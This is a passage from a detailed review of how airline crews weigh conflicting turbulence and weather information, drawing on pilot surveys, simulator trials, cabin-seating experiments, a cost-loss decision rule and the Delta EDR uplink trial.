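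Two of the unions alone had about 65,000 members, and 200 responses would be 0.3% of that. The unions may not have invited every member, so this isn't a response rate, but such a small share could easily be skewed by self-selection. Pilots who are annoyed with their weather displays have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them. The results are better evidence of what kinds of conflict occur than of how common they are. They are also weaker evidence about long ocean flights, where connections are poorer and there are fewer other aircraft.

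Nearly half of the pilots said they knew of inconsistencies between sources of similar weather information, and over 30% said these had confused their understanding of the situation. If both figures are shares of all respondents, roughly three in five of the pilots who knew of inconsistencies said they had been confused by them.

Lindholm (2024) gave different numbers in slides on the same survey. Of 180 respondents, nearly 60% called inconsistency an issue and 35% said it harmed decisions. Late responses could explain the other account's larger total, but probably not its lower percentage. If 108 of 180 pilots had reported a problem and 20 late respondents had all reported none, the share would still be 54%. The two accounts may summarise different questions. In both, about half of the pilots had noticed conflicts and about a third thought the conflicts did some harm.

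The questionnaire set no time period, so a pilot who had seen one mismatch in a career counted the same as one who saw them daily. General questions can also miss conflicts that pilots regard as normal. Carroll, Wilt and colleagues interviewed 13 pilots, seven of them from airlines, for *Examining Pilot Decision Making in Information-Rich Cockpits* (2019). Nine said at first that they had experienced conflicting information, but all 13 said they had when asked specifically about weather, traffic and navigation.

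In the NCAR survey, one pilot commented that SkyPath and WSI, two applications used by US airlines, often show turbulence differently. Another thought "conflict" was a better word than "confusion", because the two crew members may each favour a different application, mainly when working out which altitude will be smoother. Other pilots reported that they had changed course using data they later realised was old, and had flown into turbulence as a result.

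Pilots also said that having several sources helped. On a stormy day between New York and South Carolina, one crew used the tablet to plan for turbulence beyond the range of its radar and told the flight attendants about it earlier than the radar alone would have allowed.

### Which source pilots believe

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* describes an online questionnaire in which 108 airline, corporate and private pilots reported conflicts between information sources in the cockpit. They named the sources, which one they trusted and which one they acted on. Conflicts about weather were the most common, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel, which has passed a regulator's review for its intended function, and an uncertified application on the tablet.

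Most of the pilots trusted the certified system, citing its accuracy, its reliability, how recent its data were and their knowledge of how it worked. Most also acted on it, saying that they trusted it, that they were trained and required to, and that it showed the more hazardous situation. The last reason makes the result harder to interpret, because a pilot who turns away from a storm on the radar may prefer the radar or may prefer to be cautious. The results also cover only the conflicts that pilots noticed.

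In the earlier interviews, Carroll and colleagues list 16 mentions of acting on the source that showed the greater hazard and eight of acting on the most trusted source. Their table labels these as numbers of pilots, but only 13 took part. The two rules conflict when the aircraft's radar shows nothing and the tablet shows a storm.

Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information*, tried to work out how pilots combine such rules. They analysed 62 conflicts between a tablet and an installed display or a controller, which 25 airline pilots encountered in a Boeing 737 simulator. In their model, a pilot who doesn't notice the conflict acts on the primary source. One who notices it looks for an explanation if there is time, and otherwise decides without one. The pilot then tends to act on whichever source shows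 a threat to life. If neither does, the pilot goes by company procedures and the risk of breaking a rule, and then by trust in the source.

The conflicts in that simulator concerned restricted airspace and other aircraft, where the danger is fairly clear-cut. Turbulence comes in degrees and seldom threatens the aircraft itself, so "threat to life" may not help much in choosing between conflicting turbulence information. The researchers also built the model from the same pilots' answers, so it describes those pilots but has not yet been tested on others.

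FAA guidance favours installed equipment. *Pilot Perceptions on the Integration of Electronic Flight Bag Information* (Yeh, Jaworski and Chase) quotes the guidance, under which the installed flight and navigation displays are the crew's reference for manoeuvring and crews "must be able to resolve conflicts" between those displays and the tablet. The guidance helps when the tablet and the installed displays show the same type of information, such as the aircraft's position. It helps much less with clear-air turbulence, because an empty radar display does not show whether air without rain is smooth.

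Pilots' stated views of certified equipment may also differ from what they pay attention to in flight. Pokodner (2016), in *Weather Technology in the Cockpit (WTIC)*, reported that tablet weather displays showing the aircraft's position had lowered pilots' trust in onboard radar because the two displayed the weather differently. The FAA labelled this observation anecdotal, but it fits a comment in the NCAR survey that some pilots feel uneasy trusting their radar when the ground-based weather picture looks bad.

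A moving aircraft symbol could encourage this, because the map shows the aircraft's current position beside a storm image that may be 15 minutes old, as if both were current. The FAA trial that produced the observation also found that pilots made more timely decisions to avoid storms, so removing the symbol would be a poor solution.

In a Boeing 737 simulator study by Carroll, Rebensky and colleagues, pilots were more likely to detect and investigate conflicts when uncertified tablet information was more integrated into the instrument panel. But with that integration, pilots may forget which information is uncertified. In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues, 13 crews used an uncertified chart that always had a blue "EFB" header when it appeared on the front panel. Only seven crews thought the header had always been there, and one captain had never seen it.

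### Deciding with two radar pictures

Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, tested what airline crews do when radar pictures disagree. They analysed 12 two-pilot crews on simulated flights between New York and Miami. Each crew met six weather events and saw the pictures at 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles, which gave 288 decisions. Sometimes the aircraft's radar and the ground radar both showed weather, and sometimes only one did.

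Crews trusted the aircraft's radar more than the ground picture. When both showed weather, crews' confidence that it existed averaged 92 out of 100, compared with 68 when only the ground picture did. They were also much less willing to turn for weather that only the ground picture showed. As they got closer to the weather, they lost trust in either display if it showed nothing.

The crews made the decision that two airline captains had judged best in 171 of the 288 cases, or 59%. Their average confidence in their decisions was 93 when the displays agreed and 87 when only the ground picture showed weather. Disagreement made them slightly less sure, but they remained much more confident than their results warranted. The captains' judgments are only expert opinion, though, and the 288 cases are not independent, because a crew that chose wrongly at 160 nautical miles often repeated the choice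 at 80, 40 and 20.

The odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only the ground picture showed weather as when both it and the aircraft's radar did, and about half as high when only the radar did. Crews turned away in 189 of the 288 cases, perhaps too often by the captains' standard, and they were less inclined to turn away from a storm that appeared only on the ground picture. This may explain the result, which probably doesn't mean that the ground picture was the better guide.

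Bliss and colleagues also suggested that the pilot flying trusted the ground picture more, while the other pilot trusted the aircraft's radar more. That would help explain why two pilots in one cockpit favour different sources, but this difference isn't among the significant effects they list. The crews looked at still images on a desktop simulator and couldn't leave their route or ask another crew about the ride. In a real cockpit, asking another crew is often the quickest way to resolve the disagreement.

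### When two turbulence applications disagree

Neither radar picture helps much if one application shows smooth air at 35,000 feet and another shows a rough patch there. The difference may come only from their severity thresholds, or from one having updated half an hour after the other. Checking the altitude, the time and the aircraft type on both displays will clear up some conflicts.

In the remaining cases, a crew could act if either application warns or only if both do. The illustrative system in the discussion of false alarms catches 80% of rough route segments and wrongly flags 10% of smooth ones, on routes where 1% of segments are rough. If a crew has two such applications with independent errors, the rules compare as follows.

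| Rule | Rough segments caught | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Use one application | 80% | 7% |
| Act if either warns | 96% | 5% |
| Act only if both warn | 64% | 39% |

If pilots believe the worse forecast, they miss only the 4% of rough segments that both applications miss (0.2 × 0.2), but false alarms nearly double. If they wait for the applications to agree, a warning is far more credible, but they miss more than a third of the turbulence. Neither rule is right for every action, since seating the cabin disrupts a flight much less than a long detour.

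The errors of real applications are unlikely to be independent. Two suppliers may use the same weather model and pilot reports, so their applications can be wrong together. If one application were a copy of the other, their agreement would add no information, and the share of correct warnings would stay at 7%. A crew that doesn't know where each application gets its data can't tell how much their agreement should raise its confidence in a warning.

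Caution also doesn't help the crew choose an altitude if one application shows rough air at 35,000 feet and the other shows it at 37,000. The crew then needs a report from pilots who have just flown at one of those altitudes.

### What another crew can add

Almost all the pilots in the NCAR survey valued hearing other crews on the radio, known as the "party line", particularly about turbulence. One said that crews can ask several questions over the radio when a report is unclear, while a tablet showing the route makes it easier to see whether the report is relevant to their flight.

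A crew that hears of moderate turbulence at 35,000 feet can ask what type of aircraft sent the report, how long the bumps lasted, whether the aircraft was in cloud and whether the ride improved higher up. The answers change what the report means. One jolt beside a cloud, for example, calls for a different response from ten minutes of shaking in clear air.

Radio also has weaknesses. Frequencies are most crowded in bad weather, when crews need them most. A favorable report can mislead, as when another flight's smooth ride at 40,000 feet encouraged the crew of Hawaiian Airlines Flight 35. The survey may also overstate pilots' dependence on voice, because pilots were asked how often they relied on shared reports after being told that data links might reduce the sharing.

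A private data feed, such as IATA's pool of automated EDR reports, could do part of this job. It gives an exact position and altitude, doesn't depend on a pilot's judgment, and reaches crews far beyond radio range. It can also record smooth air, which crews have less reason to mention on the radio. If it includes the aircraft type and a series of readings, it also covers some of the follow-up questions.

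An EDR feed covers only aircraft whose airlines contribute, while anyone on the frequency can hear a radio report. An EDR value also can't show why a crew left an altitude or whether a nearby cloud was growing. A written report could include some of this information, and one surveyed pilot wanted to send detailed reports from the tablet in "5 or so clicks". But if airlines sent these reports over private links instead of by radio, crews at other airlines could no longer overhear them.

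Nearly 90% of respondents wanted a product that merges live turbulence data with frequently updated forecasts, so pilots want a data feed as well as the radio. The feed could probably replace many routine radio calls about the ride. The case for keeping voice calls is strongest when a report is surprising or the displays conflict, because pilots then have questions to ask.

### Training pilots to allow for old data

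Designers can't remove all the delay from a weather picture, so the FAA has also tried to teach pilots to allow for it. Pokodner reported in 2016 that researchers had completed a computer-based latency trainer, and AOPA describes how it shows pilots the problem of old radar data.

Blickensderfer, Lanicci and colleagues (2015) found in *Training general aviation pilots for convective weather situations* that a training programme improved private pilots' knowledge of datalinked weather and their skill in using it. Generic weather training may help less. Pokodner reported no measurable benefit from it in FAA research on private pilots who accidentally enter cloud while flying by sight.

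Pilots who know more about the weather don't always make better decisions. *New Technologies for Weather Accident Prevention*, by Stough, Watson and colleagues, describes a simulator experiment in which some private pilots had a display showing either a moving sequence of ground radar pictures or a storm forecast. They had a better idea of the storms' location and direction than pilots without the display. But they relied on it so heavily, and used other sources so little, that their decisions were no better. A course that teaches only how old the picture is would not address this over-reliance.

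Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021), in *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, therefore advise instructors to have pilots practise with sources that disagree. In one of their examples, the ground radar picture shows rain well to the left and clear air ahead, but the sky outside is darker ahead. The pilot should realise that the rain may have moved since the radar detected it. Most training simulators can't reproduce cockpit weather realistically, so Carroll and colleagues suggest starting with slides of mock-up displays. They also cite research in which people treated a missing source as though it agreed with the others. A blank turbulence map could easily lead pilots to make the same mistake. A trial with airline crews would be needed to show how much these recommendations help.

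Turbulence nowcasts are harder to teach than radar pictures because each one mixes forecasts, radar data and aircraft reports of different ages. A pilot who sees "updated 16:00" on the map can't tell whether a red patch comes from a fresh measurement or an old forecast. Stough and colleagues report that simulator studies supported showing the age of weather data instead of when it was created, which saves pilots from calculating the age themselves. For a turbulence map, the age of the latest aircraft report near the patch would be more useful than the age of the map.

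## From warning to action in the cabin, the altitude and the route

A crew can act before it knows which display is right. If one application shows rough air ahead and another doesn't, the captain can have everyone sit down and keep looking for evidence. The captain needs more certainty for a detour, because it burns extra fuel and requires a controller's approval. Roughly from least to most disruptive, a crew can seat everyone, slow down, change altitude or change route, and each action needs a different amount of warning.

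### Seating the cabin

In the FAA's *Turbulence Nowcast Focus Group Assessment Results and Recommendations Briefing* (2017), seven airline pilots said they wanted 10 to 30 minutes' warning in flight, to give flight attendants time to clear the cabin. Five of the seven took part at Southwest Airlines' operations centre, so the range may partly reflect one airline's procedures.

NASA and the FAA had already timed the process. *Aircraft Cabin Turbulence Warning Experiment* (Bogue and Larcher, 2006) describes three days of trials in October 2002 inside a retired Boeing 747. Working flight attendants from Delta, United and US Airways looked after 68 volunteer passengers, with cardboard boxes blocking the other seats. Between 13 and 33 passengers were out of their seats when a recorded captain's announcement began. Each airline's crew of five went through three situations twice each: after a film,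 while clearing up before landing, and in the middle of a meal service.

In one run, the attendants followed the ordinary procedure of putting the carts away, collecting rubbish and tidying the galley before sitting down. In the other, they used an expedited procedure, braking the carts, leaving them in the aisle and going straight to their seats.

Passengers fastened their belts quickly under both procedures. Of those who had been at risk, 95% were belted within 101 seconds under the ordinary procedure and 86 seconds under the expedited one. The attendants' times varied much more. The table gives each crew's slowest time for getting all five attendants belted.

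| Crew | Last attendant belted, ordinary | Last attendant belted, expedited | First attendant belted, expedited | Attendants belted after 70 seconds, expedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 seconds | 240 seconds | 105 seconds | 7% |
| 2 | 554 seconds | 116 seconds | 30 seconds | 73% |
| 3 | 606 seconds | 75 seconds | 22 seconds | 93% |

Bogue and Larcher attribute the differences in the expedited trials mainly to training and experience. Much of crew 1's delay came before anyone sat down. The first attendant in that crew to fasten a belt did so after 105 seconds, half a minute after crew 3 had finished.

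The ordinary times are not the fastest possible, because the announcement was unhurried and the researchers told the attendants to act as if they had a few minutes. These times still help explain why the airline pilots asked for at least ten minutes, which is about how long a crew takes to put a meal service away properly.

The response would probably be slower in a real cabin. The researchers told everyone to treat the warning as completely reliable, the volunteers cooperated, and the imitation food left no spills to clean up. Nobody tested a single-aisle aircraft, where one cart can block the only way back to a seat. The expedited procedure also leaves heavy carts in the aisle, which Bogue and Larcher accept as a compromise.

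In a flight test, an improved weather radar gave 80 seconds' notice of turbulence. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to decide, that leaves 70 seconds for the cabin. In the trials, 67% of the people at risk were belted within 70 seconds, and Bogue and Larcher estimated that such a system could prevent about two-thirds of injuries.

That estimate gives a passenger and a flight attendant equal weight, although attendants suffered 97 of the 123 serious injuries in the NTSB's accident study. Across both procedures, 75% of passengers but only 29% of attendants were belted after 70 seconds. Weighting those figures by who gets hurt gives:

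0.79 × 29% + 0.21 × 75% = 39%

With the expedited procedure alone, 58% of attendants were belted in time, and the warning would prevent about 62% of injuries. With the ordinary procedure, no attendants were belted in time, and the warning would prevent about 16%. The calculation assumes that a belt prevents every injury, which slightly overstates the benefit. Even so, the same 80 seconds of warning would prevent nearly four times as many injuries at an airline whose attendants sit down at once.

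Flight attendants choose between the procedures according to how urgent the captain's call sounds. Bass (1999), in *Turbulence assessment and decision making on the flight deck and in the cabin*, surveyed pilots and flight attendants and found that the two groups differed in how they judged turbulence and made decisions about it. If the captain says only "some bumps ahead", the attendants have to guess how long they have before the turbulence starts.

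### Slowing down

Manufacturers recommend a speed for flying through rough air, and the pilots can slow to it without help from the cabin crew. The jolt from a gust is roughly proportional to airspeed, so slowing from 480 to 450 knots makes it about 6% weaker. The slower speed adds 50 seconds to the flight over 100 nautical miles. It also gives the cabin crew 30 more seconds to prepare if the rough air is still 60 nautical miles away.

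Slowing down is easy but does little by itself. At high altitude, pilots also can't slow down much, because the thin air raises the speed at which the wing stalls. Slowing down makes most sense in addition to getting passengers and cabin crew seated.

### Changing altitude

Clear-air turbulence tends to occur in thin, wide layers. Sharman, Krozel and Klimenko, in *Probabilistic Pilot-Behavior Models for Clear-Air Turbulence Avoidance Maneuvers*, cite a median thickness of about 500 metres and a median width of about 50 km. A crew can often leave such a layer by climbing or descending 2,000 feet, which takes two minutes at 1,000 feet per minute, but might have to fly 20 or 30 miles to get around it. The crew also needs time to find a smoother altitude and get clearance. Private pilots in the FAA's 2017 groups wanted 10 to 15 minutes' warning to change altitude or direction.

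To examine what pilots do in practice, Sharman and colleagues followed more than 61,000 flights on three days in 2006 and 2007 with a lot of forecast severe turbulence and little storm activity. For each aircraft in level flight, they calculated how many of 12 turbulence diagnostics indicated severe turbulence in the next 50 nautical miles, then checked whether the aircraft changed altitude or direction.

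When more of the turbulence diagnostics agreed, more aircraft changed altitude, mostly by descending. Turns did not rise above the background noise in the data. Sharman and colleagues point out that descending is the quickest way out of turbulence, and that a heavily loaded airliner may not be able to climb.

A separate analysis examined about 8,200 flights entering blocks of controlled airspace. When no severe turbulence was forecast, at most 14% changed altitude. When the forecast covered more than 80% of the block at the flight's altitude, about 40% climbed or descended, and about 35% made no adjustment of any kind.

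Large passenger jets changed altitude more often than large cargo jets facing the same forecast, as one would expect if pilots consider the possible harm to people on board. Crews at some airlines also changed altitude more readily than crews at others, which suggests that airline rules affect the decision too.

This is better evidence about behaviour around turbulence than about responses to warnings. Sharman and colleagues knew what the forecast showed but not whether each crew had seen it. A crew that descended may have read the forecast, heard a complaint on the radio or felt the first bumps, while others may have known of the turbulence but stayed because they found no better altitude.

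Kicinger and Bittle (2018), in *Turbulence Avoidance Modeling*, extended this work using measured turbulence. They took more than a year of automated EDR reports from one large US airline, over 200,000 a day, and matched each flight's measurements to its radar track. They counted an altitude change within a set time of a measurement as a response to it.

That method misses the most successful responses, because an aircraft that avoids the turbulence never measures it. Kicinger and Bittle also compared flight paths with NCAR's turbulence nowcast, and this comparison can include flights that avoided the turbulence. They wanted to map the altitudes that small, large and heavy aircraft would avoid, and were still validating the model in September 2018.

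Controllers could use such maps to predict which altitudes aircraft are about to leave. The maps would be a poor basis for advising pilots, because the advice would repeat whatever crews already do, including unnecessary altitude changes.

### Changing route

Storms leave a crew fewer options, because their clouds can rise higher than the aircraft can fly. *Designing a Flight Deck Predictive Weather Forecast Interface Supporting Trajectory-Based Operations* (Wu, Duong and colleagues, 2011) reports a NASA experiment that timed how quickly pilots could plan a way around storms. The analysis covered 18 professional pilots, who each worked through 144 short scenarios on a desktop computer. The display showed the storms, their forecast movement and the aircraft's route, which the pilot could redraw with a mouse. The point where the route came closest to the weather was either 40 nautical miles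 ahead (about five minutes away) or 80.

Pilots took 21 to 37 seconds on average, depending on the scenario, to judge the route and fix it. These times cover only the thinking and drawing. The scenarios had no other traffic, no controller to ask and no wind information, and the forecast was always right.

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of looking ahead: a looping animation, a slider that set the time, and a marker that the pilot dragged along the route. The pilots liked the animation most, but which one they used made little difference to how fast they worked or how good their routes were.

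The position of the storms mattered much more. The pilots added an average of 29 nautical miles, or nearly four minutes at the simulated speed, when the original route ran through the middle of a line of storms. They added only 6 nautical miles, or about 46 seconds, when the original route had looked clear of the line's edge.

FAA guidance recommends staying 20 nautical miles from such storms. Pilots who flew around the edge of the line stayed an average of 22 nautical miles away when they started from 80 miles out and 17 when they started from 40. When the route led through the middle or a gap, there was no room for a wider margin, and they stayed only 6 to 8 nautical miles away whether they had five minutes' warning or ten.

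Pilots also changed routes that were already safe. In some scenarios, storms lay across the route but would move away and leave about 10 nautical miles of clearance. Wu and colleagues report that pilots detoured anyway on most of these trials, often to keep the full 20 nautical miles. The average clearance on these trials was only 8 to 9 nautical miles, which doesn't fit that explanation well, but the pilots did detour, adding 9 to 14 nautical miles on average.

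Turbulence forecasts are less certain than the perfect forecasts in this experiment, and rough air has no visible edge, so a crew is unlikely to plan a turbulence detour as confidently in half a minute. Dispatchers can start much earlier. Those in the 2017 focus groups wanted at least 30 minutes' notice for a flight in the air and two to three hours' notice before departure. Clear-air turbulence often lasts long enough for that much notice. Sharman and colleagues put its median lifetime at about six hours, while storm turbulence can form and disappear within minutes.

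### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worth acting on. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of the event. A crew that acts pays C whatever happens. A crew that does nothing loses L if the turbulence arrives, which averages p × L over many such decisions. Acting is cheaper on average when:

p > C / L

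The costs below are invented, because there are no agreed figures for a disrupted meal service or a broken ankle. They are in the same arbitrary units as the losses. The smaller loss might represent moderate turbulence and the larger one severe turbulence.

| Action | Cost | Act above this probability if the loss is 100 | Act above this probability if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat the cabin | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
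| Change altitude | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Change route | 30 | 30% | 3% |

If a warning has a 7% chance of being right, as in the illustrative system with many false alarms, and the loss is 100, the crew should have everyone in the cabin sit down but keep the same altitude and route. At 45%, seating the cabin, changing altitude and changing route would each be justified on its own. Crews therefore don't need a single level of trust at which they "believe" a warning.

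The actions also affect one another. Suppose seating the cabin would prevent 90 of the 100 units of loss. Once everyone is belted, a detour can prevent only the other 10 and adds 30 of its own, so it isn't worth flying even if turbulence is certain. A detour makes more sense if the turbulence could hurt people who are belted in, or if the airline puts a high value on comfort and uninterrupted service.

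The calculation for changing altitude must also account for the chance that the new altitude is rough. If the chance of turbulence is 30% at the present altitude and 25% at the new one, moving lowers the expected loss by only 5, which is less than the cost of 10. The benefit of moving depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so a warning about the present altitude alone doesn't give a crew enough to decide.

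Pilots are unlikely to do these calculations in flight, and software may do them better. Pokodner reported FAA research in which information about forecast uncertainty did not improve private pilots' decisions, but a risk assessment tool performed better than the pilots. The tool's design and a lack of training may have affected the result.

### What the rule leaves out

If the rule is applied to each warning separately, switching on the seat belt sign seems to have almost no downside. But with the illustrative system, a captain who switched it on for every warning would have it on for about 11% of route segments, nearly all of them smooth. Bogue and Larcher write that experienced passengers lack confidence in turbulence warnings and often ignore them. If long use of the sign reduced the share of passengers who obey it from 95% to 80%, four times as many would be unbelted when the turbulence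 was real. The rule should include this future risk when weighing whether to switch the sign on.

The seat-belt sign alone may also do little to protect flight attendants, who are most at risk. *EDR Uplink Quantitative Benefits Analysis* (Robinson, 2014) lists uncooperative passengers and having to keep working while the sign is on among their concerns. A captain who only switches on the sign protects some passengers but may leave attendants in the aisle. Asking attendants to sit down disrupts service more but prevents far more harm.

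Costs and losses also fall on different people. The airline pays for the fuel and the delay, while a flight attendant in the rear galley may break an ankle. The rule gives the right answer for everyone as a group only if the crew counts that injury in full.

Waiting can also help, because new reports may make the forecast more certain. A 20% chance of turbulence half an hour ahead may soon rise to 60% or fall to 5%. Pilots told Wu and colleagues that they usually make small route adjustments around weather and then see what happens. But a crew can wait only while there is still time to act. If a crew needs ten minutes to put away a meal service and the aircraft is flying at 480 knots, they have to decide 80 nautical miles before the forecast turbulence, even if the forecast would be much clearer at 40.

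### What warnings changed in simulators

The rule describes how a crew should respond to a good warning. Simulator trials can test whether better turbulence information leads crews to follow it.

In *A usability study for a real-time flight deck turbulence assessment and monitoring system*, Castano and Bass showed pilots static versions of possible displays and concluded that the next step was a test in a moving simulator, where pilots have other work to do. Bass, Castaño and colleagues (2001) report that test in *The Effect of Providing Automated Clear Air Turbulence Assessments to Commercial Airline Pilots*. Airline pilots flew a full-motion simulator either with calculated measures of turbulence or as usual, judging the ride themselves and relying on radio reports.

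Pilots with the calculated measures did significantly better on passenger safety, flight attendant safety and passenger comfort. Some displays also showed the turbulence that nearby aircraft were encountering. Pilots with these traffic displays spent less time on the radio and made significantly better decisions about passenger safety and comfort than pilots who had to ask by radio. The reported advantage did not extend to flight attendant safety.

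This is the most direct evidence that turbulence information can improve an airline crew's actions, because the comparison was controlled and the pilots had to act. However, "significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the improvement may still have been small. The displays also showed turbulence that aircraft had measured, and a forecast that is often wrong might help less. The displays were compared with the cockpit of 2001, before tablets.

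In 2015, the FAA tested messages about turbulence ahead, using alert software that Lindholm and colleagues had designed. They planned three simulations. The first would check that the parts of the system worked together and measure how long alerts took to arrive. The second would test whether the alerts helped pilots manage the cabin, and the third would compare flight decisions with and without the alerts and a nowcast display.

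Pokodner's 2016 briefing reports on the second. It lists benefits for preparing the cabin crew, coordination, and starting discussion of a route change, and describes the delay as acceptable. It gives no numbers, so the benefits could be large or slight. A programme manager's list of accomplishments, presented with a budget request, is also more likely to include successes than failures.

The last of those benefits is a little surprising, because the FAA describes this kind of message as a tactical alert, meant to warn pilots of bad weather they are going to meet, not to help them avoid it. The crews seem to have used it to avoid bad weather as well.

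The alert's timing suits the cabin better. At 480 knots, it gives at most 12.5 minutes of warning, which is near the bottom of the 10 to 30 minutes that airline pilots wanted. Half of those 12.5 minutes would have been enough for every flight attendant crew in the NASA trials to be seated using the expedited procedure, but not enough for any crew using the ordinary one.

### The Delta trial

Delta Air Lines ran the largest of these trials on ordinary flights. From August 2013 to July 2014, 68 of its line check pilots, who assess other pilots, carried tablets showing turbulence forecasts and automated EDR reports. Forty flew Boeing 737s and 28 757s.

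The purpose was partly to stop crews from avoiding safe air. Farrar, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Eddy Dissipation Rate (EDR) Uplink Demonstration Capacity and Efficiency Benefits Quantification*, explain that because of errors in pilot reports, controllers block large areas of smooth air and pilots avoid them. A presentation published by the NTSB (2016) cites an estimate that US flights waste 40 to 159 million gallons of fuel a year in search of smoother rides. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, so the potential saving is very uncertain.

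Robinson reports that pilots returned 758 questionnaires and in 462 of them (61%) named the turbulence viewer as the main reason for changing or keeping their altitude. In 68% of those 462, the pilots gave passenger comfort as the primary reason for the decision, and in 31% they gave economy or safety.

The 61% may include flights on which the viewer didn't change what the crew did, because a pilot who would have stayed at the same altitude anyway could also credit the viewer. Pilots noted an altitude change in 267 of the 462 answers, which is 35% of all the questionnaires. In most of the others they presumably stayed at their altitude, and some of those decisions mattered. One pilot stayed at 35,000 feet instead of climbing to the planned 39,000, where the viewer showed light to moderate turbulence. Another saw that a patch of chop was small and kept the most fuel-efficient altitude.

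The sample also leans towards keen users. The pilots were supposed to fill in a questionnaire after each flight, but the 68 pilots returned 758 in a year, or about 11 each, far fewer than the number of flights an airline pilot normally makes. They may have answered mainly when the viewer had been useful. Check pilots are also more experienced than most, and these pilots knew they were evaluating a new tool.

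The researchers had collected flight data from October 2012 to June 2013, before the trial, to see how crews behaved without the viewer. Comparing measured altitude changes before and after would have given stronger evidence than the questionnaires, but the benefits reported in Robinson's 2014 presentation came from pilots' answers and a computer simulation.

In an initial test, the researchers simulated about 800 Delta flights using one working week of turbulence forecasts. They assumed that a crew with the viewer would never change altitude for light turbulence and would always change it for moderate turbulence. The fleet avoided an average of 71 altitude changes a day with 20% of the aircraft equipped, and 329 with all of them equipped. Moderate turbulence still caused about 55 altitude changes a day.

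The saving comes from the researchers' assumption that each newly equipped aircraft stops changing altitude for light turbulence, so the total rises almost in step with the number of viewers. The simulation can estimate how many altitude changes crews could avoid, but it can't show that real crews would avoid them.

Other evidence is mixed. The three airline pilots in the FAA's 2019 focus groups said they would fly through light turbulence whatever its probability. If most crews do that, the viewer can save little. But the Delta pilots gave comfort as their main reason far more often than economy or safety, which suggests that crews do move for a smoother ride.

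Even light turbulence can injure flight attendants, so staying in it carries a risk that the simulation's list of benefits leaves out. If a viewer leads crews to stay in light turbulence at the best altitude for fuel, they should seat the attendants more often. Otherwise, part of the fuel saving will come from exposing attendants to injury.

### High ratings and little intended use

In the FAA's 2017 focus groups, researchers showed participants storyboards of the turbulence nowcast and asked them to rate it. The seven airline pilots gave a turbulence tool for planning in flight an average of 4.6 out of 5, but when the researchers asked how often they would consult this nowcast in flight, the recorded answer was "Would not use".

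The pilots may have thought the nowcast effective but preferred other sources. In a comment on the questionnaire, they said that in flight they were more likely to use pilot reports or what they heard on the controller's frequency than a map. This is a better explanation than that they liked the idea of a tool but not this product, because they also gave 4.6 to using the nowcast itself to check altitudes along the rest of the route.

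The pilots did expect to use the nowcast before departure, to check whether conditions had changed since the dispatcher prepared their flight package. If it showed moderate or severe turbulence on the route, they would plan a different altitude or route. Dispatchers said they would watch it continuously during flights and message the crew about moderate turbulence. If the crew couldn't avoid it, the pilots would have the attendants secure the cabin. Severe turbulence would require a change of altitude or route.

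Seven pilots looking at storyboards on the ground are a limited basis for predicting what crews will do with a working product. General Aviation News (2022) quotes a much more favorable assessment, that evaluations with airline users during development were "highly positive" and that some crew members called the nowcast a "game-changer". Without numbers, that praise is no stronger evidence than the focus groups. Since July 2026, pilots have been able to open the nowcast in flight on the National Weather Service's mobile website, so the FAA could now count how often they do.

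### From trials to daily use

Airlines have adopted these tools faster than anyone has measured their effects. *Transitioning Turbulence Research Into Airline Operations* reports that more than 12,000 Delta pilots came to use a weather application that grew out of the airline's work with the FAA, and it lists cabin management among the benefits. Use on that scale suggests that pilots find the application useful, but it doesn't show how many injuries the application prevents, because an airline can issue a tool to every pilot without measuring its effect on injuries.

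IATA lists fuel savings, lower maintenance costs and better safety among the benefits of its data-sharing programme. It presents them as the foundation of an airline's business case for joining, so they are expected benefits rather than measured results.

National injury counts can't show whether turbulence warnings reduce injuries. The US total for 2024 was the highest since 2009, despite a decade of better cockpit displays, but traffic also changed over those years, and the total might have been higher without the displays. A fairer test would compare aircraft that meet similar turbulence with and without a warning, and record when the attendants were belted. Automated EDR reports already provide the turbulence data. Airlines would have to add the time of the captain's call and the time the last attendant sat down.

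## What pilots ask to be told about a warning

A typical turbulence warning gives a severity and a location but no reasons. The best evidence on which reasons crews want is NCAR's 2022 survey of about 200 pilots, most of them at US airlines. Their comments about reasons mostly concerned decisions by controllers and dispatchers, so applying them to software is an extrapolation.

### Why pilots want reasons

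Lindholm reports that over 60% of the pilots wanted to know why controllers or dispatchers plan or change routes because of weather. The survey has no direct question about this. The closest is whether weather updates ever left pilots unsure about a controller's instructions, so the figure probably comes from sorting written comments. If so, the exact percentage depends on how the researchers sorted them, but many pilots must have raised the subject unprompted.

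Some of the comments show how knowing a controller's reasons would change a crew's response. One pilot wrote that a controller who steers a flight towards bad weather near an airport almost always plans to turn it away in time, but often doesn't mention the plan unless the crew asks. A crew that knows about the turn can accept the heading, but otherwise it may refuse or start planning a diversion. Another pilot complained of clearances straight across a line of strong storms, with no explanation and no hint of a later change.

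Knowing the reason for an instruction can also help a crew find a mistake that the instruction alone might not reveal. On one flight from New Orleans to Houston, the proposed route went north, where storms rose above 50,000 feet. It was based on the mistaken belief that the aircraft could fly no more than 50 nautical miles offshore. The crew's actual limit was 162 nautical miles, and they flew south over the water instead.

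Lindholm infers that software which recommends an action should also let pilots see the basis for it. That seems reasonable, and the need may be greater with software, since pilots can radio a controller to ask for a reason but can't question a text message. But pilots may want a controller's reasons partly to predict the next instruction, and that motive doesn't apply to a turbulence warning because no further instruction follows it.

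Zhang, Liu and Hußmann provide more direct evidence about software in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, for which they interviewed four experienced pilots for about an hour and a half each. The pilots wanted a system to explain its suggestions, especially when these differed from what they expected. One said that a pilot who disagrees needs to know why the system chose a different option, and can then accept or overrule it.

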